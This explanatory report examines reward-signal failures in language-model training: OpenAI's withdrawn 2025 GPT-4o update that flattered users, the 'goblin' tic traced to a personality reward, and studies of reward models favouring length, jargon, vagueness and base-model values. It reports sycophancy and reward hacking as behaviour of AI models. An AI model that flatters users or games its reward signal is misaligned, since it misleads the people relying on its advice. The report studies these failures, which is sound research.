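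Bias towards agreement may also depend on who rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that it is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since that person may share a misconception in the prompt. The high figure for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own prompts, fits this conjecture, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to settle it. Users who rate a chatbot's responses in ordinary use are also judging answers to their own prompts, and OpenAI had added such ratings to the reward for the GPT-4o update that it withdrew for flattery in 2025.

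## Two faults in ChatGPT traced to reward signals: flattery and goblins

OpenAI began releasing that update to ChatGPT users on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. The new version of GPT-4o flattered people, and OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. After watching early use over the weekend, the company concluded on Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

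A year later, OpenAI traced a less serious fault to a reward signal. Its models had begun mentioning goblins in answers about unrelated subjects.

### A new signal in the reward

OpenAI had already made five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, mostly to its personality and helpfulness. For each one, staff tested many small changes to the training separately, combined them into a single model, and evaluated the result. The model first learned to imitate good answers written by people or by existing models. Reinforcement learning followed, using several reward signals for whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether users liked it, and whether it followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The weight on each signal affected how the model behaved.

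The April update changed how training used feedback from users, along with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and the freshness of its data. It added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI considers these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it concluded that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The ratings probably contributed, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory also made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

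Each change had looked beneficial by itself. To see how that can happen, suppose, with invented numbers, that the combined reward for a flattering answer is 0.7 points lower than for a frank one, and that three changes each shift the gap by 0.3 points in favour of flattery. Any one change would leave the flattering answer 0.4 points behind, but all three together would put it 0.2 points ahead. Optimization can turn even a small advantage into a strong habit.

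OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment. It did not report retraining the model without the thumbs ratings, so nobody outside the company knows how much of the flattery they caused.

A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had given a simpler explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI promised to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight. That may help if people tire of flattery, but participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to return to the sycophantic adviser, so a measure based on whether users come back could also favour flattery.

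### Why the tests missed it

Before the launch, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results were generally good. None of these tests measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec explicitly discourages it. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the launch checks. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm that a malicious user might cause.

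Sycophancy is also easy to miss in a single answer. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes how GPT-4o replied to someone who had left rubbish hanging from a tree in a park without bins. The model called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins. The top-voted human answer said that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply is polite and contains no obvious factual error, so it could easily pass a test of accuracy or tone.

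OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group of users given the new model with those of other users. The small group seemed to like the new model. But the measures in such tests included thumbs ratings, the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had just added to the reward. A policy trained to earn more thumbs-up clicks would likely do well on them whether or not its advice had improved, so the A/B test was a poor substitute for a gold reward.

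The clearest warning came from expert testers, who talk to each new model before its release in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Nobody had specifically asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable measurements and launched the model, a decision it later called wrong.

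OpenAI then promised to treat behavioural faults, including deception and personality problems, as possible reasons to block a launch even when the measurements looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch checks, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates. These changes make the company more likely to catch a flattering model before release, but they don't commit it to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward.

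### Later measurements of sycophancy

OpenAI trained its next major model, GPT-5, directly against sycophancy. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored the model's answers for sycophancy in conversations that resembled real use, and used the scores as another reward signal. It considered this more effective than editing the system prompt.

On a fixed set of messages that might provoke a bad response, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and the latest version of GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. A version that reasons before answering scored 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers from the main model were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

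The baseline was the GPT-4o then in use, not the version OpenAI had withdrawn in April, so an unusually bad predecessor doesn't explain the size of the difference. A more serious doubt is that the policy may have learned to exploit the grader's mistakes. OpenAI does not say whether it used the same grader for training and testing. Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-5 and other models with their own measure, and WTOP News' *AI is giving bad advice to flatter its users* (2026) reports that they found some sycophancy in every model.

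Some users objected to the change and asked for GPT-4o back. *Adam Newgas's Shortform* suggests that OpenAI could conclude either that sycophancy is dangerous or that a model's popularity depends heavily on it. The complaints are weak evidence for the second conclusion, because when GPT-5 launched, users also faced tighter limits and, in Newgas's view, less capable models.

The trend is hard to follow in more recent OpenAI reports. Neither OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August report on ChatGPT's new default models, nor its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists a section on sycophancy in its table of contents. The August report does test for emotional reliance, using long simulated conversations designed to provoke bad answers. GPT-5.6 Sol's messages followed OpenAI's policy 96.1% of the time, compared with 98.9% for the previous default model, and OpenAI describes the two as largely comparable.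 A model could do well on this test and still be too quick to take a user's side in a quarrel.

In October 2026 OpenAI was still citing the reduction of more than two-thirds from GPT-5, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. By then the company had retired GPT-4o, and at least 13 lawsuits alleged that the model had caused harm. Digital Trends also says that researchers from City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and that the nonprofit laboratory Transluce reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions.

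Informal tests are harder to interpret. For TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to agree that social media had made people happier and more connected, and it agreed only in part. In a fresh conversation, the journalist suggested that social media had made people lonelier, and ChatGPT's answer began "Broadly, yes". The journalist saw this as a slight shift towards the user's opinion. But a model that consistently treated social media as more harmful than good would have given much the same pair of answers.

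### The goblins

Another remedy in OpenAI's first post about GPT-4o was to let users choose among several default personalities. ChatGPT later offered this choice. The training for one personality, called Nerdy, led to the goblins. Nerdy's system prompt described an enthusiastic, playful mentor who should "undercut pretension through playful use of language".

OpenAI first noticed the pattern in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model sounded oddly overfamiliar, so staff checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem alarming. Use of both words rose further with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports that some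 users were seeing "goblin" in "almost every conversation".

OpenAI then looked at which responses contained "goblin". The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so the word was about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest. If ChatGPT had simply picked up an internet trend, the mentions would have been spread more evenly.

The playful system prompt explained part of this, but not why goblins became more common from one model to the next. To find out, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to help compare answers that its models had produced during reinforcement learning. It matched answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The task had to be the same because a fantasy story is more likely to mention goblins than an answer about tax, and the two may also receive different rewards.

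The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out in the audit. It scored the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets. If creatures had no effect on its scores, this would have happened in roughly half the datasets by chance.

This is good evidence that the reward encouraged goblins, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the word. An answer with a goblin in it is probably more playful in other ways, which a reward for playfulness would also favour. Replacing the goblin with a plainer image and scoring the answer again would separate the two effects. OpenAI doesn't report such a test, say how large the advantage was, or explain why answers with creatures had one.

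### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. In the formula for the optimal policy, the probabilities for each prompt depend only on the rewards for that prompt, so perfect optimization would have confined the goblins to responses under the Nerdy prompt. But training adjusts one network that handles every prompt, so a change made for one kind of prompt can affect responses to others.

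To see whether this had happened, OpenAI tracked mentions during training with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions remained much rarer without the prompt, but both rates grew by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions with the prompt had tripled from 100 to 300 per ten thousand answers, mentions without it might have tripled from 1 to 3 per ten thousand.

OpenAI concluded that the style had transferred from the Nerdy training. Another influence on both settings could also have produced the parallel growth. A training run without the Nerdy reward would help rule that out, but OpenAI does not describe one.

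Training data written by the models themselves may have reinforced the habit. Developers often use answers that a model produced during reinforcement learning as examples for the next round of imitation training. If the reward has made mentions of goblins more common in those answers, the next model learns to mention goblins even where no reward for them applies. It then does so more often, and some of those answers may end up in later training data. OpenAI searched the imitation data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

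GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. That fits a feedback loop through the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may have affected it directly as well.

### The repairs

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and the reasoning version of GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often afterwards. For future training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out data containing creature words.

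These repairs came too late for GPT-5.5. Employees who tried the model in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction to its prompt. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction was never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were unambiguously relevant. OpenAI also published a command for running Codex without the instruction. The instruction suppressed the habit but didn't remove it from the network. OpenAI's account gives no figures for a model trained after the repairs, so it doesn't show how well they worked.

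### Liking flattery and liking goblins

Users did prefer many of the agreeable answers, but nobody intended to reward mentions of goblins. OpenAI wanted a playful personality, and its measure of playfulness gave higher scores to answers with a particular kind of metaphor. A better measure of the same personality would probably have prevented the goblin problem.

Goblins are also much easier to detect than flattery. A program can count the word, compare answers with and without it, and remove training examples that contain it. To measure flattery, someone has to judge whether the praise was deserved, and a person who enjoys the praise may judge badly.

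Neither incident is a clean test of a reward model trained on comparisons. When a rater compares two answers, the rater's mood and the topic affect both ratings alike, but a thumbs-up rates a single answer, and users choose whether to click. A model trained to predict these clicks could partly learn which conversations attract praise rather than which answers deserve it. OpenAI does not explain how it turned the clicks into a reward.

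It doesn't identify the primary reward signal either. If that signal came from a reward model trained on paid raters' comparisons, those comparisons had been restraining the flattery, which would count in their favour. The signal could also have come from a language model that graded answers against the Model Spec. The source of the Nerdy reward is also unclear. OpenAI might have trained a reward model on comparisons, or given a language model a description of the personality and asked it for a score.

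### Process failures or a deeper fault

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, found OpenAI's first explanation of the GPT-4o episode thin, but compared the second to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was in a model's personality (Willison, 2025). Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* is more critical of the company's choices. It argues that OpenAI gave too much weight to whether an answer immediately pleased the user, and lists the episode alongside other release decisions that month, such as launching GPT-4.1 before publishing a safety report.

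OpenAI's own account strongly supports this reading. The company had no launch test for flattery, a fault named in its Model Spec, and it overrode the testers who noticed something wrong. But better procedures would only have stopped the release, without changing the ratings that rewarded flattery.

Several critics focus on those incentives. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, wrote that the episode was "far from just being a training methodology problem". The software engineer Sean Goedecke suspected that people objected to the update because its flattery was clumsy, and that a subtler version might have pleased them. Goedecke expected companies to keep facing pressure to build one, much as social media companies do with their recommendation feeds. In the study that WTOP News covered, Cheng and colleagues described "perverse incentives for sycophancy to persist", because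 the feature that harms users also keeps them engaged.

OpenAI made GPT-5 less sycophantic even though some users had liked the old model, which counts against the most pessimistic version of this view. But to do so, it had to add a signal against the behavior that users' approval was rewarding, which supports the critics' point that approval alone is the wrong target.

The essay *The goblins are the paperclips* refers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which an AI system told to make paperclips turns every available resource into them. It calls the goblin episode the cleanest evidence so far for the kind of optimization that arguments like Bostrom's assume, in which a system satisfies its stated goal by an unintended shortcut.

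The episode does show training amplifying a habit that its designers never meant to reward, and that habit appearing where the reward did not apply. It provides no evidence for the more alarming parts of the thought experiment. GPT-5.4 was not pursuing goblins as a goal or resisting correction, and mentions fell once OpenAI withdrew the personality. The more immediate worry is that the same process could reinforce a less conspicuous habit, such as a slight tendency to reassure, without giving anyone a reason to start an audit. Users and employees noticed this one because "goblin" is a strange word in an answer about software, and OpenAI still took about four months from the first measurement to trace the cause.

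## Formatting, jargon and vagueness: where reward models differ from the people they imitate

Readers sometimes want bullet points, technical vocabulary and sweeping generalities, so a reward model that favours them may be predicting its raters correctly. To find out whether the model copies its raters' preferences or exaggerates them, researchers need to compare how people and models judge the same pairs of answers.

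### What people reward

People prefer formatted answers, but only mildly once other differences are taken into account. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where users compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. They added measures of style to a Bradley–Terry model, which helps separate the appeal of bold text from the chatbot's general appeal.

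An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% better odds of winning. In an otherwise even contest, that raises the chance of winning from 50% to 52.6%. Greater length improved the odds by 8.3% and a more varied vocabulary by 16.8%. Lists had no reliable effect of their own, partly because they tend to appear in long answers with a lot of bold text.

Surveys of what people value can miss these preferences. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed ratings from 1,396 people who had first said how much they valued qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety. The survey did not ask about length, formatting or the wording of refusals, but these features predicted the ratings at least as well as the researchers' text-based measures of the qualities it did ask about. Participants whose written comments asked for shorter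 responses gave length less weight in their ratings, but their survey answers did not predict that weight.

### Changing one feature at a time

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. It used pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, because votes on ordinary answers don't show whether people prefer lists themselves or the careful answers that often contain them.

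GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote its answer to add the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions, so any general effect of rewriting should appear in both. In one example, the plain answer is that exercise "helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight", while the jargon version uses the terms "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis".

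Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice served as the human verdict. The researchers then calculated two numbers for each model and feature:

- Skew is the share of pairs in which the model favours the version with the added feature.
- Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's.

Suppose a reward model scores the jargon version of the exercise answer at 1.5 and the plain one at 1.2, while two of the three judges choose the plain one. This pair raises both the skew and the miscalibration. If the judges had also preferred the jargon version, the pair would have raised only the skew.

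A high skew is a fault only if people don't share it. People and a model can also have equal skews but disagree on individual pairs. If each chose the jargon version in 20 pairs out of 100, but never in the same pair, both skews would be 20% and the miscalibration would be 40%.

### How far the models departed from people

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four open reward models with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters. Averaged over the five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs.

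The reward models came closest to people on structure. They favoured the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did, and disagreed with the majority on only 12.6% of pairs. The gap was wider on length, where the models favoured the longer version 60.1% of the time and people did so 33.7% of the time.

Preference models chose the answer with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, so they did not favour jargon overall, but people chose it in only 20.9%. On both jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with the majority of people on more than half of the pairs, so choosing at random would have matched people better. One question asked how researchers had studied the generation of clarifying questions. People preferred an answer that described particular methods, while the models preferred one that touched on eight broad headings, such as "Data Utilization" and "Diverse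 Applications".

The reward models chose the more sycophantic answer slightly less often than people, who chose it about half the time. But GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as judges, chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. Replacing a trained reward model with a general-purpose language model could therefore make sycophancy worse.

These are small samples. People chose the longer version in about 30 of the 89 pairs that had a clear majority, which leaves a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. The four reward models had also trained on the same collection of comparisons, so their results are not independent.

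The verdicts on individual pairs are even less reliable. The published agreement rates imply that all three judges chose the same answer in only 14 of the 89 length pairs and 19 of the 85 sycophancy pairs. Three people flipping coins would all agree a quarter of the time, although the judges could also declare a tie. For these two features, the skew is more informative than the miscalibration. The judges were unanimous more often on jargon (29 of 91 pairs) and vagueness (56 of 98), which are also the features where the models differed most from the judges. However, the judges for vagueness were the researchers.

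### Where the difference may come from

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source in 2,500 of the comparisons used to train the reward models. When only one of the two answers had a list-like structure, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time.

The reward models' 47.5% skew on jargon is closer to that 54.4% than to the human judges' 20.9%. A plausible explanation is that technical words often accompany real expertise, so preferred answers contain slightly more of them, and a reward model can lower its loss by rewarding the words themselves. People usually reject a rewrite that adds jargon without expertise, but the model often doesn't.

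On the rewritten pairs, the correlation between each feature and the choices averaged +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people, so the models tended to reward features that people slightly disliked.

The study's judges were not the raters whose choices had trained the reward models, so part of this gap may come from a difference in taste between the two groups.

### Retraining on counterexamples

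To correct the models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training comparisons in which neither answer had a given feature and asked GPT-4o to add it to the losing answer. The winner stayed the same. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these altered comparisons for each feature. For structure and jargon, they also included some ordinary comparisons.

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 percentage points to 10. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed. The improvement came mainly from two features:

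| Feature | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Before retraining, the reward models favoured structure and sycophancy no more than people did. After retraining, they favoured them less than people did. This is a likely result of training on the altered comparisons, because the added feature always appears in the losing answer. A model can learn from them to mark down every list, including the ones people want.

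*RewardExplainer* (2026) applied a similar approach to three reward models, using six biases its method had identified. Training on counterexamples reduced the biases more than training on the same number of ordinary comparisons, so extra training alone does not explain the improvement.

### When voters choose the plainer answer

Rewritten answers are artificial, so Liu, Miao and colleagues (*BiasReducer*, 2026) tested reward models on real votes from Chatbot Arena. They collected 1,000 cases in which the voter rejected an answer that was at least 30% longer than the other answer and had at least as much formatting. On average, five open reward models agreed with the voter in only 32.8% of these cases.

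One of the five, a 1.7-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, agreed with only 22.9% of the votes. Yet other models in that series had penalized padded maths solutions in the tests by Fein and colleagues. A reward model that resists obvious padding may therefore still fail to recognize when a person prefers a shorter answer. In the large-scale stage of building the series' training data, Liu and colleagues left the filtering to language models and an earlier reward model, so a preference those models shared could have remained in the data.

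The 32.8% figure measures agreement only on votes that went against length and formatting, so a reward model that had correctly learned that most voters like fuller answers would also do badly. Some of those votes are probably careless too.

*BiasReducer* then edited the weights that turn each network's internal state into a reward, to make the reward depend less on features such as length and formatting. Average agreement rose to 50.8%. Almost any push towards shorter answers would raise agreement on this test, so the policies trained with an edited reward model are better evidence. A small Qwen policy went from 274 words per answer to 331 when trained with the original reward model, but only to 285 with the edited one. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of the policy's answers 4.29 out of 10 with the original and 4.53 with the edited one. A Llama policy also wrote less with the edited reward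 model, at almost the same quality.

### What changes with scale

Larger reward models trained on more comparisons might stop relying on such shortcuts. Aouad and colleagues found steeply diminishing returns from more data, but they used another reward model as their standard, and it may have had stylistic biases of its own.

Wang and colleagues, at Alibaba's Qwen team, trained the WorldPM reward models, with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, on 15 million comparisons from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. They paired replies to the same question and treated the one with more net votes as preferred. They then tested the models against several outside standards. In a smaller trial, a reward model trained only on votes from the mathematics forum did about as well on general tests as one trained on every subject.

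Scale helped most clearly with deceptive answers, such as fluent ones that contained a planted error or went off topic. The loss fell as a power law in the amount of data for every model size, so each doubling cut it by roughly the same percentage.

On six tests with checkable answers, in areas such as mathematics, coding and science, the benefit depended on model size. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on none of them. The 7-billion model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, while the 72-billion model improved on all six.

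On subjective tests, where the label records someone's opinion of which answer is better, scaling up did not steadily improve results. The loss soon levelled off or began to rise, and the 72-billion-parameter model did no better than the 7-billion-parameter one.

Wang and colleagues also measured how strongly the models' choices on unseen forum comparisons correlated with length and formatting. The correlation generally fell with larger models and more training data, but it stayed above the correlation between style and the votes. This is more direct evidence of exaggeration than the rewritten pairs provide, because the models' choices and the votes concern the same replies, and the votes come from the same source as the training data.

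The course of training suggests why. Very early on, the model correctly predicted 82% of the comparisons in which voters preferred the longer reply, but only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter. The first figure then stayed roughly constant, while the second rose slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data. "Longer is better" is an easy rule that works for most pairs, and learning the exceptions takes far more examples. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested were trained on about 80,000 comparisons, so they may have learned the rule without enough of its exceptions.

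### Two readings of the flat line

The lack of progress on subjective tests could mean that training on more comparisons helps a reward model spot mistakes but doesn't teach it what people value when neither answer is wrong. Wang and colleagues instead suspect that the tests are flawed. If a test's labels favour long, heavily formatted answers, a reward model that stops favouring them will score lower even as its judgement improves.

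To check this, they combined each model's reward with measures of length, lists, headers and bold text, and fitted the weights separately for each test. This correction lowered the loss on Chatbot Arena votes and on GPT-4's labels, and the benefit grew with model size and training. With it, the 72-billion-parameter model generally beat the 7-billion one but remained slightly behind on GPT-4's labels.

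They also used the reward models to choose the best of 256 answers, and had AI judges score the results on two standard benchmarks. Scores on Arena Hard, which instructs its judge to value concise answers, improved up to about 10 million training comparisons. AlpacaEval's instructions ask only for the best output "from a human perspective". Its uncorrected scores closely followed answer length, and the largest model's score peaked at 600,000 comparisons. Whether further training looked useful therefore depended partly on the judge's instructions.

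Even tests with supposedly correct answers can contain stylistic clues. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2 for surface features that separate right answers from wrong ones. Length and formatting strongly predicted wrong answers in the section on staying on topic, but none of 95 candidate features separated right from wrong in the section on precise instructions. This difference may partly explain why the best model on the benchmark did much better on the first section than on the second, although precise instructions may simply be harder.

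Style better explains why larger models didn't help on the subjective tests than why more training comparisons didn't. On HelpSteer2, where trained annotators followed written guidelines, correcting for style barely changed the results, and more data still didn't help. On the other two subjective tests, more data brought no clear benefit even after the correction. Wang and colleagues leave open the question of why more comparisons didn't help.

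Noise in the votes may limit how accurately reward models can predict them. For *Search Arena* (2025), experts judged 100 pairs of answers from chatbots with web search and agreed with the original users' votes 68% of the time, excluding ties. The best of Wang and colleagues' fine-tuned models correctly predicted 68.9% of Chatbot Arena votes after correction for style. The platforms differ, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but there may be little more for a reward model to learn from single votes.

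As with length, part of the preference for certain styles may reflect real quality rather than error. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted the Compar:IA rankings for style, 36 of 116 chatbots moved by at least ten places, but the adjusted rankings did not demonstrably match independent tests of ability any better.

The forum training did help the model on other tests. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 72-billion-parameter model on about 7,000 HelpSteer2 comparisons, with and without the forum training first. The forum training raised its accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes from 64.8% to 66.7%, and on a coding test from 60.8% to 69.3%. They concluded that progress on subjective questions depends less on adding data than on finding better ways to collect and model preferences.

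A later experiment did find gains from scale in creative writing, where no answer key exists. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters to choose between stories, and used their choices to train policies. When the judges gave verdicts without first writing out their reasoning, policies gained about 136 Elo points with each doubling of judge size, enough to win about 69% of contests against the policy trained by the smaller judge.

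But the standard was again a model, with 32 billion parameters and trained on votes for Reddit stories. It agreed with 79% of those votes on stories written by people, which does not show that it could judge the policies' stories well. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated stage opened with the same line. A judge comparing two stories written for the same prompt can easily miss such repetition, because each story can look good on its own.

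## Values that come from the base model instead of the raters

The biases towards length, agreement and jargon all had some basis in raters' choices, even where the reward model exaggerated them. Other preferences may come from the base model, the language model that a reward model starts from, rather than from the raters. The base model has already been trained on an enormous amount of text, and whatever it learned about love, money or authority is still in the network when training on the comparisons begins.

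### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) looked for such preferences by having ten leading open reward models score every possible one-token answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This meant scoring about 128,000 tokens for reward models built on Llama 3, Meta's family of open language models, and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2, Google's. Because this search covers every token, it is certain to find the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, whereas sampling from a policy shows only what the policy is likely to write.

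One developer trained two of the ten reward models on the same comparisons, building one on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma model gave its highest score to "LOVE". The Llama model gave its highest score, 3.36, to "freedom", with "LOVE" close behind at 3.25. From that gap, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that 53% of raters would choose "freedom" over "LOVE".

Both reward models gave very low scores to words for some minority groups, even though the question was about the greatest thing ever. Christian and colleagues suspect that these scores come from the comparisons rather than the base model, because answers that mention these groups often appear as the rejected, harmful option in safety data.

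They also compared the reward models with people, using a website where 12,515 visitors had made 1.8 million choices between things, people and ideas from Wikipedia. On average, a reward model and the visitors put about 65% of pairs in the same order, while two reward models agreed on about 78%. The visitors ranked the universe first, but the reward models ranked it 320th on average, out of more than 7,000 items. The visitors were not a representative sample, and they saw pictures, so the reward models' raters might have disagreed with them too.

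This first study found only weak evidence that the base model mattered. By itself, a shared base model explained 27% of the variation in how closely the reward models' rankings agreed. But similarity in RewardBench rank predicted agreement much better, and the base model added little once the analysis included that similarity.

### Agency and communion

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference using word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. One list contains agency words, which concern a person's own goals, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability". Another contains communion words, which concern relationships, such as "love", "family" and "friendship". The researchers tested the same ten reward models with 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

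When the question was about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. Both differences reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The reversal rules out the simpler explanation that each family gives certain words high scores whatever the question.

The differences were medium-sized, with a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43. Cohen's d is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread around them. If both sets of rankings follow bell curves, a d of 0.4 means a randomly chosen ranking from the family that favours a kind of word is higher than one from the other family about 61% of the time.

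The Llama-based models favor agency only relative to the Gemma-based models. Their ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of 2.3 agency words and 3.7 communion words, compared with zero and five for the Gemma-based models.

A second set of word lists, covering five moral concerns, gave less consistent results. When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But only the difference for care reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. Llama-based models ranked authority words higher in both cases, which looks more like a tendency to score those words highly than a value placed on authority.

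Comparing finished reward models also doesn't rule out other explanations, such as differences in model size or training recipe. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, while none of the six Llama-based models had more than 8 billion, and most of the developers used their own training recipes.

### The same split in the language models

If the reward models inherited the difference, it should already exist in the language models they started from. Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that a small Llama model and a small Gemma model gave to 82 nouns from the lists as answers to the same questions. They found a difference in the same direction, both in the versions trained to follow instructions and in the earlier versions that had only been pretrained.

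They then treated the difference between the two language models as if it were a reward. The rearranged formula behind DPO makes this possible, because it gives the reward as β times the logarithm of the trained probability over the starting probability, plus a constant. Any two language models therefore define a reward that would turn the first into the second. In practice, the raw logarithm gives huge values to junk tokens that neither model would ever write, so the researchers weighted it:

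score = average of the two probabilities × log(Llama's probability / Gemma's probability)

Suppose Gemma answers "Love" 60% of the time and Llama 20%. The score is 0.4 × log(0.2/0.6), or about −0.44. A junk token scores almost zero even if its probability is one in a billion under one model and one in a trillion under the other, a ratio of a thousand to one.

To check the measure, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". The measure ranked all ten highest among the differences between the copy and the original.

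For the small Llama and Gemma models, "Freedom" had the highest score, at 0.50. "Love" scored −0.39, and only a formatting mark scored lower. The researchers repeated this for all 21 pairings of Llama 3 models up to 70 billion parameters with Gemma 2 models up to 27 billion. "Freedom" scored above "Love" every time, and the gap mostly grew with model size, so the difference is not limited to small models.

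The 2025 study had already found another sign that reward models inherit preferences from their base models. Many of the reward models gave higher scores to words more common in English, even after Christian and colleagues adjusted for how positive the words were. Pretraining makes a language model assign higher probability to common words, but raters have no obvious reason to prefer them as an answer to this question.

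### Training on identical comparisons

The best evidence comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves. They started from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion, and trained both with the same comparisons, settings and Bradley–Terry loss. They trained one pair on about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, and others on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 from a separate collection.

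The researchers saved the Skywork pair after every 1,000 training steps and scored the words again each time. The gap was widest at the first checkpoint, narrowed over the next few, and levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing.

The largest score changes during training brought the two models closer together. The Gemma-based model's scores rose for agency words such as "choice" and fell for "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model's scores rose for "families" and "marriages" and fell for "accuracy" and "decision". The comparisons therefore contained some information about these values, but not enough to erase the differences that came from the base models.

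Training on more comparisons reduced the difference between Llama and Gemma, and the choice of dataset mattered little. Christian and colleagues estimate that counteracting the difference took about 100,000 comparisons or more. That is about three times the number of prompts for which OpenAI's contractors ranked responses for InstructGPT, although each ranking yielded several comparisons. Many open reward models were trained on fewer than 100,000.

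A reward model built on a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen, favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. Its gap with the Llama-based model did not narrow during the Skywork run, even after 106,000 comparisons, and may have widened.

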